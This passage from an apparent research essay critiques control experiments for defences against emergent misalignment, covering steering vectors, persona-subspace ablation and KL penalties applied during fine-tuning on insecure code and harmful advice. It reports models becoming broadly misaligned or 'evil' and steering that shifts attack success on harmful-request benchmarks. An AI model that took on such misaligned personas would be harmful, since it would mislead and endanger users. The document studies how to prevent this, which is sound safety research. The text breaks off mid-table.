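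For ablation to zero, the control direction should match the average activation as well as the variance, because ablation removes both. Suppose that activations along one direction are −1 and 1, and along another 9 and 11. Both directions have a variance of 1, but ablation moves activations by 1 along the first and by about 10 along the second. The comparison also needs several draws of the control direction, because one heavily used direction might represent the language of the text and another its formatting, and ablating them could affect learning differently.

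Nadaf had already used the same method to extract subspaces of equal rank for writing style and topic. Both were good candidates for control runs, but no training run used either. Ablating the style subspace would test whether removing another meaningful subspace also prevents misalignment. The test would be imperfect, since about 18% of the shared persona subspace lies within the style subspace.

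Concept ablation comes closer to such a test. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* reports that ablating hand-picked principal components reduced misalignment more than ablating the top-ranked or random ones. The top-ranked components capture the largest changes fine-tuning made to the activations. The size of the change along a direction therefore doesn't explain the whole effect, although ablating the top-ranked components may have achieved part of it.

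### A direction for another trait

A direction that the model uses heavily may have nothing to do with character, so a separate control is needed to test whether steering along any character-trait direction would prevent an evil persona from forming. Grant and colleagues ran this control with a sycophancy vector, rescaled to the norm of the evil vector. The model kept 95% of its evil score, so trait vectors in general don't provide the protection.

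They also tried each vector on the other trait's training data without rescaling, and the results were asymmetric.

| Training data | No steering | Vector for the same trait, strength 1.5 | Vector for the other trait, strength 1.5 | Vector for the other trait, strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil (evil score) | 91.7 | 44.5 | 87.1 | 81.4 |
| Sycophantic (sycophancy score) | 94.1 | 56.2 | 80.6 | 59.2 |

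The sycophancy vector is a reasonable control for the evil vector, but the reverse isn't true. At strength 5, the evil vector prevents sycophancy almost as well as the sycophancy vector does at 1.5. A researcher who used the evil vector as the control might wrongly conclude that any strong vector prevents sycophancy.

Measurements on the original model predicted this asymmetry. With the evil vector at strength 5, the gradient became attenuating along both trait vectors, but with the sycophancy vector it was still amplifying along the evil vector at the steering layer. Researchers can therefore check a proposed control before training. If a control vector prevents the target trait anyway, they must still determine whether the two directions share something or the intervention has a generic effect.

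Another option is a direction that has failed validation, meaning that it did not do what its label suggests. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* includes an ablation of one such direction, on the reasoning that any change in behaviour would point to generic disruption. A training experiment could use the same kind of control. Since the failed direction is extracted from real activations by the same method as the target, the model probably uses both to a similar degree, but researchers should still measure this.

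If the target overlaps with a known direction, researchers can also remove the overlap. Nadaf's persona subspace has a mean cosine of 0.565 with the "assistant direction", which represents the model's default helpful character, so ablation might have worked by disrupting the model's general behaviour as an assistant. Nadaf made the subspace perpendicular to the assistant direction and repeated the training. The model still gave no misaligned answers, and its mean alignment score was 92.4 out of 100, compared with 34.0 after ordinary training, so the effect does not depend on the overlap. Ablating only the assistant direction would show whether that is enough to produce the same effect.

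### The target direction on harmless data

The intervention might reduce the trait whatever the training data contain. In that case, a lower score after training on harmful data wouldn't show that the intervention had blocked anything the data taught. To find out, researchers can apply the same intervention while training on harmless data and subtract its effect there:

[Y(harmful, off) − Y(harmful, on)] − [Y(harmless, off) − Y(harmless, on)].

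The developers of preventative steering ran the half of this comparison that uses harmless data, on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained the model on ordinary medical answers and, separately, on answers it had generated itself, which should hardly change its behaviour. Without steering, neither dataset made the model evil, more sycophantic or more prone to hallucinate. With steering, sycophancy and hallucination fell from their normal levels to around zero, while scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, barely changed.

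These runs were meant to check for side effects, and the MMLU scores are reassuring. But the runs also show that steering can reduce a trait even when the training data would not induce it, as we would expect from overshooting. Overshooting could also explain part of the reduction on harmful data.

The evil score was already close to zero in the harmless runs, so it could hardly fall. The same problem affects Nadaf's benign fine-tune with the persona subspace ablated, which produced no misaligned answers. For traits that the original model rarely shows, researchers need a measure that can fall below the original model's level, such as the probability of a harmful answer relative to that of a safe answer to the same prompt.

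### A model that has learned less

Even if the effect depends on both the direction and the harmful data, the intervention may be making that data harder to learn in general. A random-direction control can't rule this out. It shows that the choice of direction matters, but ablating the chosen direction could still interfere with everything the data teaches.

An intervention might reduce misalignment only because the model learns less from its training data. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* therefore compares its ablated models with ordinary ones trained on fewer insecure examples, which were much more misaligned at the same coding skill. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ordinary training on the full dataset produces a model that writes vulnerable code 60% of the time and gives misaligned answers 20% of the time. Ordinary training on a third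 of the data lowers these figures to 40% and 9%, while ablation with the full dataset lowers them to 40% and 1%. The fair comparison for the ablated model is the one trained on less data, because the two write vulnerable code equally often. Of the 19-point fall in misalignment under ablation, 11 points could come from weaker learning, and the other 8 need another explanation.

This control assumes that using less data approximates the intervention's effect on learning. Early stopping or a lower learning rate might reduce the narrow skill and the misalignment in different proportions than using less data does. It would be safer to try more than one of these methods and use the least misaligned model at each level of skill as the control.

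Grant and colleagues added a harmless trait to the data by putting every malicious response in capital letters, so the model could learn malice and capitalization from the same examples. A selective defence should block the malice but still let the model learn the capitalization. A simple program counts the capital letters, so this measure doesn't depend on the judge that scores evil.

| Strength of the evil vector | Evil score | Capital letters |
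|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.2 | 98.5% |
| 1 | 61.1 | 96.5% |
| 2 | 32.5 | 57.9% |
| 3 | 18.4 | 11.5% |
| 9 | 1.4 | 11.0% |

At strength 1, the model keeps 66% of the evil score and 98% of the capitals, so steering is clearly selective. At strength 2, which Grant and colleagues used in their main experiments, it keeps 35% of the evil score and 59% of the capitals. At strength 3, it loses more of the capitals than of the evil score. The strongest settings prevent the evil persona almost completely, but largely by stopping the model from imitating the training responses at all.

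They chose strength 2 to make the comparison with inoculation prompting fair. Undefended training produced 99.4% capitals on a separate set of questions. They used the smallest set of prompts that kept at least half of that, which gave 54.8%, and strength 2 gave the closest result, 50.8%. The comparison needs this kind of calibration because two defences that look equally effective against evil can differ greatly in how much else they block.

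The amount of training also affects how selective a defence looks. With the same inoculation prompts, the model had learned only 9% as much capitalization as the undefended model after one epoch, but 51% as much after three. Measuring after only one epoch would have made the prompts look much less selective.

The developers of preventative steering tested a more practical narrow skill by teaching Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts about events after its training cutoff. This training could also make the model more willing to invent things. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy on these facts from about 6% to 93%. With enough steering to bring hallucination back to its original level, accuracy was 79%, so the model learned less but still learned most of the facts.

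### The narrow task after ablation

Before the ablation experiment, Nadaf similarly required that the ablated model's adherence to the narrow task, giving bad financial advice, stay within five percentage points of the ordinary model's. Adherence fell from 0.902 to 0.000, but it was 0.894 when a random subspace was ablated instead.

To claim selective prevention, a researcher has to show that the broad misbehaviour disappeared and the narrow behaviour remained. Here both disappeared, so the result can't support that claim. The ablated model's mean alignment score was about 93, while the original model scored 95 with a weak random vector added. On this scale, the ablated model is hard to tell apart from one that never saw the bad advice.

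Nadaf argues that a more weakly trained model would be incoherent or would become misaligned later, whereas the ablated model was coherent and aligned at every checkpoint. But the original model is also coherent and aligned, so a model that had learned almost nothing would pass this test.

But the fall in adherence doesn't show that the model failed to learn. As Nadaf points out, adherence comes from the same alignment scores as the main result. It applies a threshold of 50 to the scores on questions close to the training topic. If ablation raises every answer's score above 50, adherence automatically falls to zero. For a benign fine-tune, the same rise gives perfect adherence, so the 1.000 that Nadaf measured there doesn't show that the model could still learn under ablation.

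The choice of data makes this worse because reckless financial advice is itself a kind of misalignment, so the model may have no narrow skill to keep once the broader trait is gone. Nadaf suggests testing whether the ablated model can still play a bad adviser on request, using a score that doesn't depend on alignment, but did not run this test on that model. Putting the bad advice in capital letters could also show how much the model learned from it.

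Insecure code avoids part of this problem because researchers can check code for vulnerabilities separately from the model's answers to general questions. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with rank-32 LoRA, and ablated a misalignment direction in the later layers throughout training. Of 800 answers per condition, about 38 (4.75%) were misaligned without ablation, 13 (1.6%) with it, and 35 (4.4%) when they ablated a random direction instead. The model wrote insecure code 8.0% of the time with the misalignment direction ablated, compared with 10.4% in the random control.

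Compared with the random control, ablation removed most of the misalignment and little of the narrow behaviour. The comparison with ordinary training is less clear. Drake and Eberstadt report 27.8% insecure code for the undefended model, which would mean that even random ablation removed most of the narrow behaviour. That would be surprising, since random ablation hardly affected misalignment. The 27.8% comes from a separate set of results, so the two evaluations may not be comparable. Scoring all three models on the same coding prompts would show whether random ablation does reduce the narrow behaviour this much.

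This is better evidence of selective prevention than Nadaf's result, even though the effect is smaller and comes from a single seed. But a third of the misalignment remained, so training evidently produced it in some other way as well, or the ablation was incomplete.

*BLOCK-EM* (2026) suggests that a related method can produce larger selective effects. It reports a penalty that discourages fine-tuning from strengthening a fixed set of internal features. Across six kinds of training data, the penalty reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% without harming performance on the target task. The misalignment returned with prolonged training, apparently through other features or layers. It did not return in Nadaf's ablated model, possibly because a model has to keep learning from harmful data before it can become misaligned in another way.

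### A direction fixed before training

Researchers often extract a direction from a model that is already misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt, for example, took theirs from the misaligned and aligned answers of LoRA models. This ties the direction to the behaviour, but it also lets the outcome influence the choice of direction. The direction may fit peculiarities of the evaluation questions, or it may be a by-product of the first training run and not a cause of the misalignment.

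*Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* finds the directions to ablate using only the training data or the fine-tuned model's answers to generic chat prompts, not the evaluation questions. *BLOCK-EM* selects features and evaluates the result on separate data. Both precautions reduce the risk of fitting the intervention to the evaluation, but concept ablation still requires a completed fine-tuning run to find its directions.

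Nadaf's persona subspace came from the original model, so later results couldn't influence the choice. Ablating the same subspace also worked with a different training dataset, reckless advice about extreme sports, where it reduced misaligned answers from 25.9% to 0.0%. The subspace is therefore unlikely to reflect a quirk of the financial data, though the narrow behaviour disappeared in this run too.

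A drawback of fixing the direction before training is that ordinary training may never teach the model to use it. A direction extracted from a finished fine-tune at least reflects a change that training made. Researchers can get some of the advantages of both approaches by fixing the direction in the original model and then measuring whether ordinary training increases the model's reliance on it. They could also extract a direction from one training run and ablate it in another with a different seed and dataset.

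### What each control leaves open

| Control | Rival explanation removed | Rival explanation left standing |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | The data would not have produced the misbehaviour | Any disturbance during training would have prevented it |
| Random direction with the same norm or rank | Any disturbance of that size or rank would work | Any direction that the model uses heavily would work |
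| Random direction with the same variance and average | Any heavily used direction would work | Any direction for a character trait would work |
| Direction for another trait | Any trait direction would work | The target direction lowers the trait whatever the data contain |
| Target direction on harmless data | The effect has nothing to do with harmful data | The intervention makes the harmful data harder to learn in general |
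| Ordinary training that learns less | Weaker learning accounts for the whole effect | The choice of direction was fitted to the outcome |
| Direction fixed before training | The choice of direction was fitted to the outcome | Ordinary training would have produced the misbehaviour without using this direction |

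## Varying strength, sign and timing

The control runs described so far change the direction or the data. A researcher can also keep both fixed and vary the strength of the intervention, its sign, or the training steps at which it is active. Almost any explanation can account for a single before-and-after comparison, but a wrong one is less likely to predict how the effect varies across a range of strengths or training steps, or what happens when the researcher subtracts the vector instead of adding it.

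### What a dose-response curve can add

A dose-response curve plots an outcome against the amount of a treatment. For steering, the dose is ε. The earlier one-dimensional example predicts that the model's own activation along v will end at 1 − ε, so it falls steadily as the dose rises and, at negative doses, exceeds the level that ordinary training would produce.

Generic disruption predicts a different shape. A vector and its negative have the same length, so they disturb the activations equally, and disruption should affect behaviour similarly in both cases. If Y(ε) is the misbehaviour after training at dose ε, the change from ordinary training splits into two parts:

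same for both signs = [Y(ε) + Y(−ε)]/2 − Y(0)

opposite for the two signs = [Y(ε) − Y(−ε)]/2.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ordinary training gives 24% misaligned answers, steering towards the trait gives 4%, and steering away gives 36%. The first part, the average change across the two signs, is −4 points. The second, half the difference between steering towards and steering away, is −16 points. Disruption could explain the 4 points but not the 16. Even the 4 points may not all come from disruption, because a rate can't fall below zero, and this alone makes the effects of the two signs unequal in size.

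Even a smooth dose-response curve with the right sign doesn't identify the mediator. The researcher controls the mediator only through the dose, and everything else the vector does to training also varies with the dose. If steering reduces both the persona and the model's tendency to imitate its training answers, both will fall smoothly as the dose rises, and so will any behaviour that depends on either.

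In the experiment that put malicious answers in capital letters, Grant and colleagues obtained a smooth curve for capitals too, although the evil vector has no obvious connection to capitalization. Capitals made up 99.2% of letters at strength 0.5, 80.5% at 1.5, 21.7% at 2.5 and 4.1% at 6. That curve alone does not show that models learn to write in capitals by way of an evil persona.

Comparing the two curves shows that steering looked selective only at low strengths. The evil score fell most steeply between strengths 0.5 and 1, from 81.9 to 61.1, while the capitals score hardly changed. The capitals score fell most steeply between 2 and 2.5.

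### Putting doses on a common scale

A value of ε means little on its own. For a persona vector, ε = 1 supplies the whole average gap between, say, evil and ordinary answers. This is a natural unit for how much of the trait the vector supplies, but it doesn't show how much the vector disturbs everything else. For that, the researcher needs the length of the added vector relative to a typical activation:

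r = |ε|·‖v‖ / ‖h‖.

This ratio matters because each component of the model rescales the residual stream to a standard length before reading it. If h and v are perpendicular, the original activation makes up 1/(1 + r²) of the squared length after steering, which is 92% at r = 0.3, 50% at r = 1 and 10% at r = 3. Although steering only adds a constant, a large enough one drowns out the original information. Nadaf's doses of 0.10 to 0.30 were such ratios, so other researchers can compare their doses with his.

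Grant and colleagues report raw strengths. They trained four models on the same malicious data, with a vector extracted separately for each model.

| Model | Evil score without steering | At an intermediate strength | At strength 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 91.7 | 33.3 (strength 2) | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 90.4 | 42.2 (strength 2) | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 92.6 | 62.5 (strength 3) | 22.8 |
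| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.9 | 55.8 (strength 6) | 23.1 |

Llama might be harder to protect than the smaller Qwen models, or its vector might be shorter relative to its activations. We can't tell which from these numbers. The strength of the intervention also depends on the number of steered layers. Grant and colleagues steered one layer, but other researchers steer every layer, and those additions accumulate because the residual stream is a running sum.

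The ratio needs an upper limit because very high doses destroy the model's coherence. At strengths from 100 to 5,000, coherence was zero and the models produced strings of unrelated words and code fragments, so their evil scores of at most 0.3 are not evidence of successful prevention. At strength 100, the activation along the evil vector, measured without steering, ended at −862, compared with about −23 in the original model.

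### Sweeps on the trait itself

On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the evil score fell from 91.7 without steering to 63.3 at strength 1, 33.3 at 2 and 2.8 at 9. In control runs on the same data, the sycophancy vector lowered the score less at strength 5 than the evil vector did at 1.5. This is stronger evidence than a comparison at one strength, where the control vector might just have been too weak.

Grant and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on a harmless trait, talking like a pirate, which gave a pirate score of 95.2. Steering with the pirate vector reduced the score to 73.4 at strength 1.5 and 2.5 at strength 3, while a random vector of equal length at strength 3 left it at 89.2. Adding the pirate vector to the original model at strength 3 gave a score of only 0.1. A vector can therefore prevent a trait at a strength that doesn't induce it, so selecting only vectors that induce the trait would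 have excluded this one.

Optimism allows a test of the overshooting prediction because the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is already optimistic enough for its score to fall. The score started at 77.7 and rose to 88.7 after ordinary training on optimistic answers. If steering only removed the need to learn more optimism, the score should have stayed near 77.7, as it did with inoculation prompting (78.5). With the optimism vector at strength 2, it fell to 67.5, below its starting point, which supports overshooting.

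A proposed mediator should also change with steering strength as the behaviour does, but sometimes it doesn't. When the same model learned to answer in Spanish, the initial gradient along the Spanish vector was strongly attenuating at strengths 1.5 and 3 but slightly amplifying at 2, the strength used in training. Steering at 2 still prevented the trait completely, with a score of 0.0 compared with 79.2 in the undefended model. The initial gradient therefore can't have determined the outcome in that run, although measuring it only at 1.5 would have suggested that it explained the outcome well.

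Comparing two methods is also difficult because equal coefficients don't mean equal effects. The fact-learning test of preventative steering dealt with this sensibly by comparing accuracy on the new facts at the strength where each method brought hallucination back to the original model's score of about 20. Steering during training needed a coefficient of 1.25 and lowered accuracy by 14 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Steering the finished model away from hallucination needed 2.0 and lowered accuracy by 56 points, to 37%.

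Steering the finished model also reduced its score on general knowledge, so some of the 56 points could come from damage unrelated to how the model learned the new facts. The result may still mean that the finished model uses the hallucination direction to recall those facts, and that steering during training made it store them differently.

### A vector that changes refusal more than its own trait

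A dose-response curve can suggest the wrong mediator, as it did with the hallucination vector. Tang and colleagues steered three models with this vector at strengths from 0 to 3, in steps of 0.25, while fine-tuning them on hallucinated answers. They measured hallucination and attack success on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests.

| Model | Attack success, strength 0 | Attack success, strength 3 | Hallucination measure, strength 3 |
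|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

Most of the fall in attack success happened by strength 1.25, when the models were still hallucinating about as much as before, with the hallucination measure above 96% on every model. Someone who plotted only attack success would miss this and see a large effect that grows with strength on the two Qwen models. They might then conclude that models learn to comply with harmful requests by learning to hallucinate.

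Tang and colleagues suggest that persona vectors are partly entangled with refusal, but the fine-tuning data may also matter. Without steering, attack success on Llama was 61% after training on hallucinated answers but only 8% after training on sycophantic ones, so the hallucination data seem to erode refusal. Steering may mostly have prevented that erosion, possibly because the hallucination vector partly represents a tendency to answer rather than decline. A model that learned to counteract such a vector would decline more often, whether or not the answers it did give were accurate.

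The details of the curves deserve less weight. On Llama, attack success fell to a minimum of 14.5% at strength 2.25, then rose to 22.0% at strength 3. Each point comes from one training run, and Tang and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so the rise could be due to excessive steering or to differences between seeds. The falls of 39 to 85 points are much harder to attribute to chance because they appear on all three models.

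The improvement is also less complete on XSTest, another set of unsafe prompts. The two Qwen models still complied with roughly 25–30% and 37–43% of its requests at the doses where attack success on HarmBench had nearly vanished. For sycophancy steering, even the direction of the effect differs between benchmarks. On the 14B Qwen model, attack success on HarmBench was 48% with and without steering, while compliance on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%. On Llama, attack success rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while XSTest compliance fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%.

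None of this would have shown up in the usual checks, because MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points within any sweep and coherence stayed flat or rose slightly. To find out which behaviour a vector prevents, a researcher has to measure several behaviours at each dose and see which one responds first.

### Steering away from the persona

Drake and Eberstadt found a reversal in sign. Steering a 7B model away from its persona direction during training on bad medical advice roughly doubled misalignment. With the first seed, misalignment rose with the steering scale, from 24.0% without steering to 37.8% at scale 2 and 51.2% at scale 4.

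An earlier version of the paper had only one seed for this result. The newer version has three, and at scale 4 misalignment rose by 23 to 27 points in every seed, while a new random direction for each seed lowered it in all three. Disruption is a poor explanation for a doubling, because the measure counts incoherent answers as not misaligned, so disruption would be more likely to lower the rate than to raise it.

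Drake and Eberstadt explain the result as compensation. Subtracting the persona makes the bad advice harder to produce, so training builds more of the persona to make up for the loss, and the surplus remains when the subtraction stops. The one-dimensional example behaves in just this way. With ε = −1, the model's own activation ends at 2 instead of 1. The two steps in the first seed are also nearly equal, at 13.8 and 13.4 points, as they would be if each extra unit of subtraction added the same amount of persona. (Misalignment rates needn't be proportional to activations, so this is only suggestive.)

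Another explanation is that the later layers change. During training, they receive activations shifted away from the persona and learn to produce bad advice anyway. When the steering stops, their inputs move towards the persona relative to those they were trained on, which could increase misalignment even if the earlier layers hadn't changed. Measuring the activation along the persona direction in the finished model, without steering, would help distinguish the two explanations. If the earlier layers compensated, the activation should be higher than after ordinary training. For the evil vector with the opposite sign, Grant and colleagues found lower activations than in the original model, which gives some support to compensation by earlier layers in that case.

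A larger problem is that a model could learn to cancel a constant shift on almost any data, because the shift makes its predictions worse. Compensation may therefore not be evidence, as Drake and Eberstadt take it to be, that the persona mediates the misalignment produced by ordinary training on bad medical advice. Suppose the researchers trained the model on good medical advice while subtracting the same vector. If misalignment rose there too, the vector would have caused it, and the reversal would reveal little about how the bad advice works. This is a serious possibility, because in the harmless-data runs described earlier, adding a trait's vector reduced sycophancy and hallucination even when the data taught neither.

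Steering with the other sign, towards the persona, gives limited evidence about what causes broad misalignment. Doing this during training on insecure code produced no broad misalignment, so Drake and Eberstadt conclude that pushing a model along the direction during training isn't enough to produce it. But compensation predicts the same result, because a model that receives extra persona during training learns to supply less of its own. Misalignment from code was already close to zero at this model size, so it couldn't fall much further.

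Steering away from the persona while training on insecure code would be a sharper test. If the compensation explanation is right, misalignment should appear in a model that ordinary training leaves with almost none. Steering towards the persona while training on bad medical advice would be just as useful. Misalignment should then fall below the 15.5% to 19.4% seen in the random runs, and the researchers could separate the part of the effect that reverses with the sign of the steering from the part that doesn't.

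Drake and Eberstadt also draw the practical lesson that removing a persona direction works for covert data such as insecure code but can backfire for overtly harmful data such as bad medical advice. Their experiments don't isolate the effect of the data type, because the operation (ablation or subtraction), the model size and the training method all changed along with it.

Nadaf's results suggest that the operation matters more. Bad financial advice and reckless sports advice are both overtly harmful, and ablating the persona subspace on either reduced misalignment to zero. Ablation fixes the component's value, so the model can't compensate along the same direction at that layer. Subtraction lets the component grow back, so "removing the direction" is a misleading name for it. The reversal is therefore not evidence that ablation would fail on medical advice.

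### A weaker response to the same vector

If a model learns to counteract a vector, adding that vector to the finished model should have less effect than before. Bhalla and colleagues found that a model trained under steering responds less to the same vector afterwards. This result fits overshooting, but a weaker response at one dose could have two causes.

Suppose the trait's expression is k(c + ε), where c is the model's own activation along the vector and k is how strongly later layers respond to it. An ordinary model has k = 1 and c = 0. One trained model has learned an offset, so c = −1. Another has learned to respond less strongly to the vector, so k = 0.5.

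| Dose added to the finished model | Ordinary model | Learned offset (c = −1) | Weaker reading (k = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

At a dose of 2, the two trained models behave identically. Testing a range of doses distinguishes them, because an offset shifts the whole curve while a weaker reading flattens it. A model with an offset has moved away from the trait but keeps its full sensitivity, so a prompt that pushes hard enough back toward the trait could restore it. Flattening would offer some protection against such prompts, at least along that direction.

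This test also needs a model that is known to respond. Drake and Eberstadt added a persona direction to the 32B model they had fully fine-tuned on insecure code, and misaligned answers stayed at or below 0.25%. They sensibly treat the result as inconclusive. The model may have become resistant to the persona, but their positive control, an instruction-tuned model that should have become misaligned, didn't respond either, even after they recalibrated the doses.

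A reduced response shows that training under steering changed how the model handles the vector, but not that ordinary training would have increased the model's use of it. A model could learn to counteract any vector that makes its predictions worse, including one that the data would never have led it to use.

### When the trait and the defence appear

Varying the timing of an intervention could provide evidence about how a behaviour forms that a comparison of finished models can't provide. If ordinary training builds a behaviour through a direction at some stage, blocking the direction at that stage should affect the behaviour more than blocking it afterwards.

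The evil trait forms early in training. In Grant and colleagues' main experiments, the undefended model had an evil score of 91.7 after three epochs (439 optimizer steps). A separate run of one epoch (147 steps) already gave 90.0. On the milder malicious data, the score was 35.0 after 100 steps and 34.3 after 439. These runs used different learning-rate schedules and sometimes different seeds, but most of the change clearly happens in the first third of training. An "early" intervention that lasted for half the run would cover the whole period in which the trait normally forms.

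Steering also takes effect early. The steered model's evil score rises quickly and then stays level, while under inoculation prompting the score rises gradually. The attenuating gradient is strongest at the start. At layer 20, the steered model's own activation along the evil vector moved from −22.8 to about −30.2 and then varied by only 0.6 over the second half of training. The effects of the vector and the data seem to have reached a balance.

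Checkpoints of the steered model gave very different results when Grant and colleagues switched the vector off and measured which way the malicious data would push them. The average cosine with the evil vector rose from 0.0122 at the start of training to 0.0308 at the end, so the push became more aligned with the vector. The cosine also rose for pirate speech, from about 0.02 to 0.04, and for capital letters, from below 0.01 to 0.10. This suggests that the model would start to acquire the trait if someone removed the vector and continued training on the same data, although a cosine measures a gradient's direction and not its size.

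Applying the vector late works surprisingly well. When Grant and colleagues steered an already evil model during a second round of training, the reduction in evil grew with steering strength, from 8.9 points at strength 0.5 to 88.4 at strength 9. At each strength they also tested on a model steered from the start, the two reductions differed by at most 2.8 points.

The final score therefore depended almost entirely on the steering strength, with little effect from the model's history. The trait may still form along this direction in ordinary training, but the success of steering isn't good evidence for that, because steering works just as well when it is applied too late to prevent the trait from forming.

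In some training runs, an early intervention would have no broad misalignment to prevent. When Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned their 32B model on insecure code, they tested it at eight points from step 11 onwards. Misalignment never exceeded 0.75%, while the rate of insecure code rose from 3.1% at step 11 to 13.9% at step 67. This counts against the idea that the model first becomes broadly misaligned and then learns to confine the behaviour to code.

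### Early, late and released arms

The two small models used earlier show why timing can separate mechanisms. Suppose training has two phases, each lasting until the loss stops falling. In the one-dimensional steering example with ε = 2, the outcome is the activation c without the vector. In the two-cue example, the outcome is the output on the conflicting input (−3, 1) with x1 restored.

| When the intervention is active | Steering: final c | Ablation of x1: output on (−3, 1) |
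|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | −0.8 |
| Both phases | −1 | 1 |
| First phase only | 1 | 1 |
| Second phase only | −1 | 0.1 |

With steering, only the last phase matters. When the vector is removed after the first phase, c is at −1 and the gradient towards the trait is twice as large as it was at the start. Further training then returns c to 1, which is consistent with what Grant and colleagues measured in their steered checkpoints. With ablation, the first phase has a permanent effect, because the model has already fitted the data using x2. When x1 returns, no error is left to train the model to use it.

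That permanence depends on how much the model still has to learn when the ablation ends. If the researcher restores x1 after ten steps of ablated training, the weight on x2 has reached 0.40 and the remaining error is 0.60. Ordinary training then brings the weights on x1 and x2 to 0.18 and 0.46, so x1 contributes 0.54 of the output on (3, 1). Without the ablation, x1 contributes 0.9, and if the ablation lasts until the model fits the data, x1 contributes nothing.

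Testing formation in a language model therefore requires at least three arms besides ordinary training and training with the intervention throughout. In the early arm, the intervention is on only while the behaviour would normally form, which for the evil data means roughly the first hundred steps. In the late arm, it is on only after that. In the released arm, it is on for a complete training run, and training then continues without it on fresh examples of the same kind. Each arm needs a matched random control that switches on and off at the same steps.

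| Explanation | Early arm | Late arm | Released arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training builds the behaviour through the direction, but only in an early stage | Misbehaviour stays low | Misbehaviour remains | Misbehaviour stays low |
| The data keep pushing the model to use the direction | Misbehaviour returns as reliance on the direction grows | Misbehaviour remains, at least in part | Misbehaviour returns as reliance on the direction grows |
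| The model learns to counteract a steering vector | Misbehaviour returns | Misbehaviour falls as far as with steering throughout | Misbehaviour returns |
| The intervention slows learning in general | Misbehaviour returns as the narrow skill improves | Misbehaviour remains | Misbehaviour returns as the narrow skill improves |

The first two rows are versions of the formation claim. Three of the four explanations predict that misbehaviour returns on release, so its return alone does little to distinguish between the explanations. The researcher also has to save checkpoints after release and ablate the direction in each one. If the formation claim is right, misbehaviour and the model's reliance on the direction should increase together, much as they do in ordinary training. If misbehaviour returns but ablating the direction no longer reduces it, the model has learned the behaviour in some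 other way.

Ablation needs particular care in the late arm because it blocks gradients along the direction, which tends to preserve whatever the model has already learned there. The behaviour can then reappear as soon as the researcher switches the ablation off, even if the direction was no longer important for learning. A late steering arm doesn't have this problem, but it can push the model away from a trait that formed in another way. Running both arms would be more informative than running only one.

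Differences in how much the arms learn could easily be mistaken for effects of timing. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that in most cases misalignment rose as training loss fell. They also trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, some of which repeatedly raised the rate during training. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had both lower loss and better alignment than the other. The largest such advantage shrank as they sampled more answers, and they found no schedule that produced a clearly better-aligned model at a similar loss.

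An early arm that ends with less misalignment and a higher loss may therefore have learned less, regardless of the direction's effect. The arms should match on training loss as well as on the number of steps without the intervention. If an early arm matched on both still had much less misalignment, that would be notable, because changing the schedule alone didn't produce such a reduction in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

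The learning rate can also hide a return of misbehaviour. Many fine-tuning runs, including those of Grant and colleagues, reduce the rate steadily to zero. If a model is released near the end of such a run, the remaining training can barely change it, so misbehaviour would stay low under every explanation in the table. Holding the rate constant, or restarting it at release in every arm, would let the model change enough that misbehaviour could return.

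## Testing behaviour, and what a match cannot show

In most of the experiments described so far, the researcher asks the finished model questions it never saw in training and finds that it answers like a model that never acquired the unwanted trait. This match does not by itself show that the direction mediated the generalization, because several other things can also produce it, and the answers to held-out questions are often the same whichever one is responsible.

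### Five histories with one ending

Suppose that ordinary training on bad medical advice makes a model broadly misaligned. Training on the same data with an intervention leaves the model answering general questions as it did before. At least five histories could lead to this result:

- Ordinary training would have built the misalignment through the direction, and the intervention blocked it.
- Ordinary training would have used another route, which the intervention also suppressed.
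- The intervention weakened learning in general, so the model learned too little from the data to become misaligned.
- The model did become misaligned, but only in contexts that the test questions don't include.
- The intervention pushed the model away from the trait harder than the data pushed towards it.

Only the first of these is the formation claim. More than one can also be true of the same model.

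D'Amour and colleagues described the general problem in 2020 and called it underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data similar to the training data but behave differently on other inputs. In their experiments, models that differed only in their random seed had nearly equal test scores but diverged on stress tests such as corrupted images. The two-cue models likewise differed on the input where the cues conflict. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) point to a similar failure in reinforcement learning, where an agent can stay competent in new surroundings while pursuing a goal its developers did not intend.

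Better stress tests can reveal differences between two models, but even models that give the same answer to every possible prompt could have different histories.

### The same result without a direction

If a match were good evidence that a direction mediated the trait, defences that don't target any direction shouldn't produce equally good matches. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared both kinds of defence on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using insecure code and subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. One defence was preventative steering with an evil vector. Another added a penalty to the loss:

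loss = ordinary loss + 0.1 × KL divergence from the original model.

The KL divergence measures how far the model's predictions on the training examples have moved from the original model's. It penalizes every change, whether or not the change is related to malice.

A third defence mixed 5% harmless examples from a general dataset into the training data. Kaczér and colleagues chose examples that deliberately misaligned models predict much worse than an aligned model does, so that learning them should favour aligned behaviour. For each model, the table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions, then the percentage of harmful answers on the narrow task.

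| Training data | No defence | Evil vector | KL penalty | Selected harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
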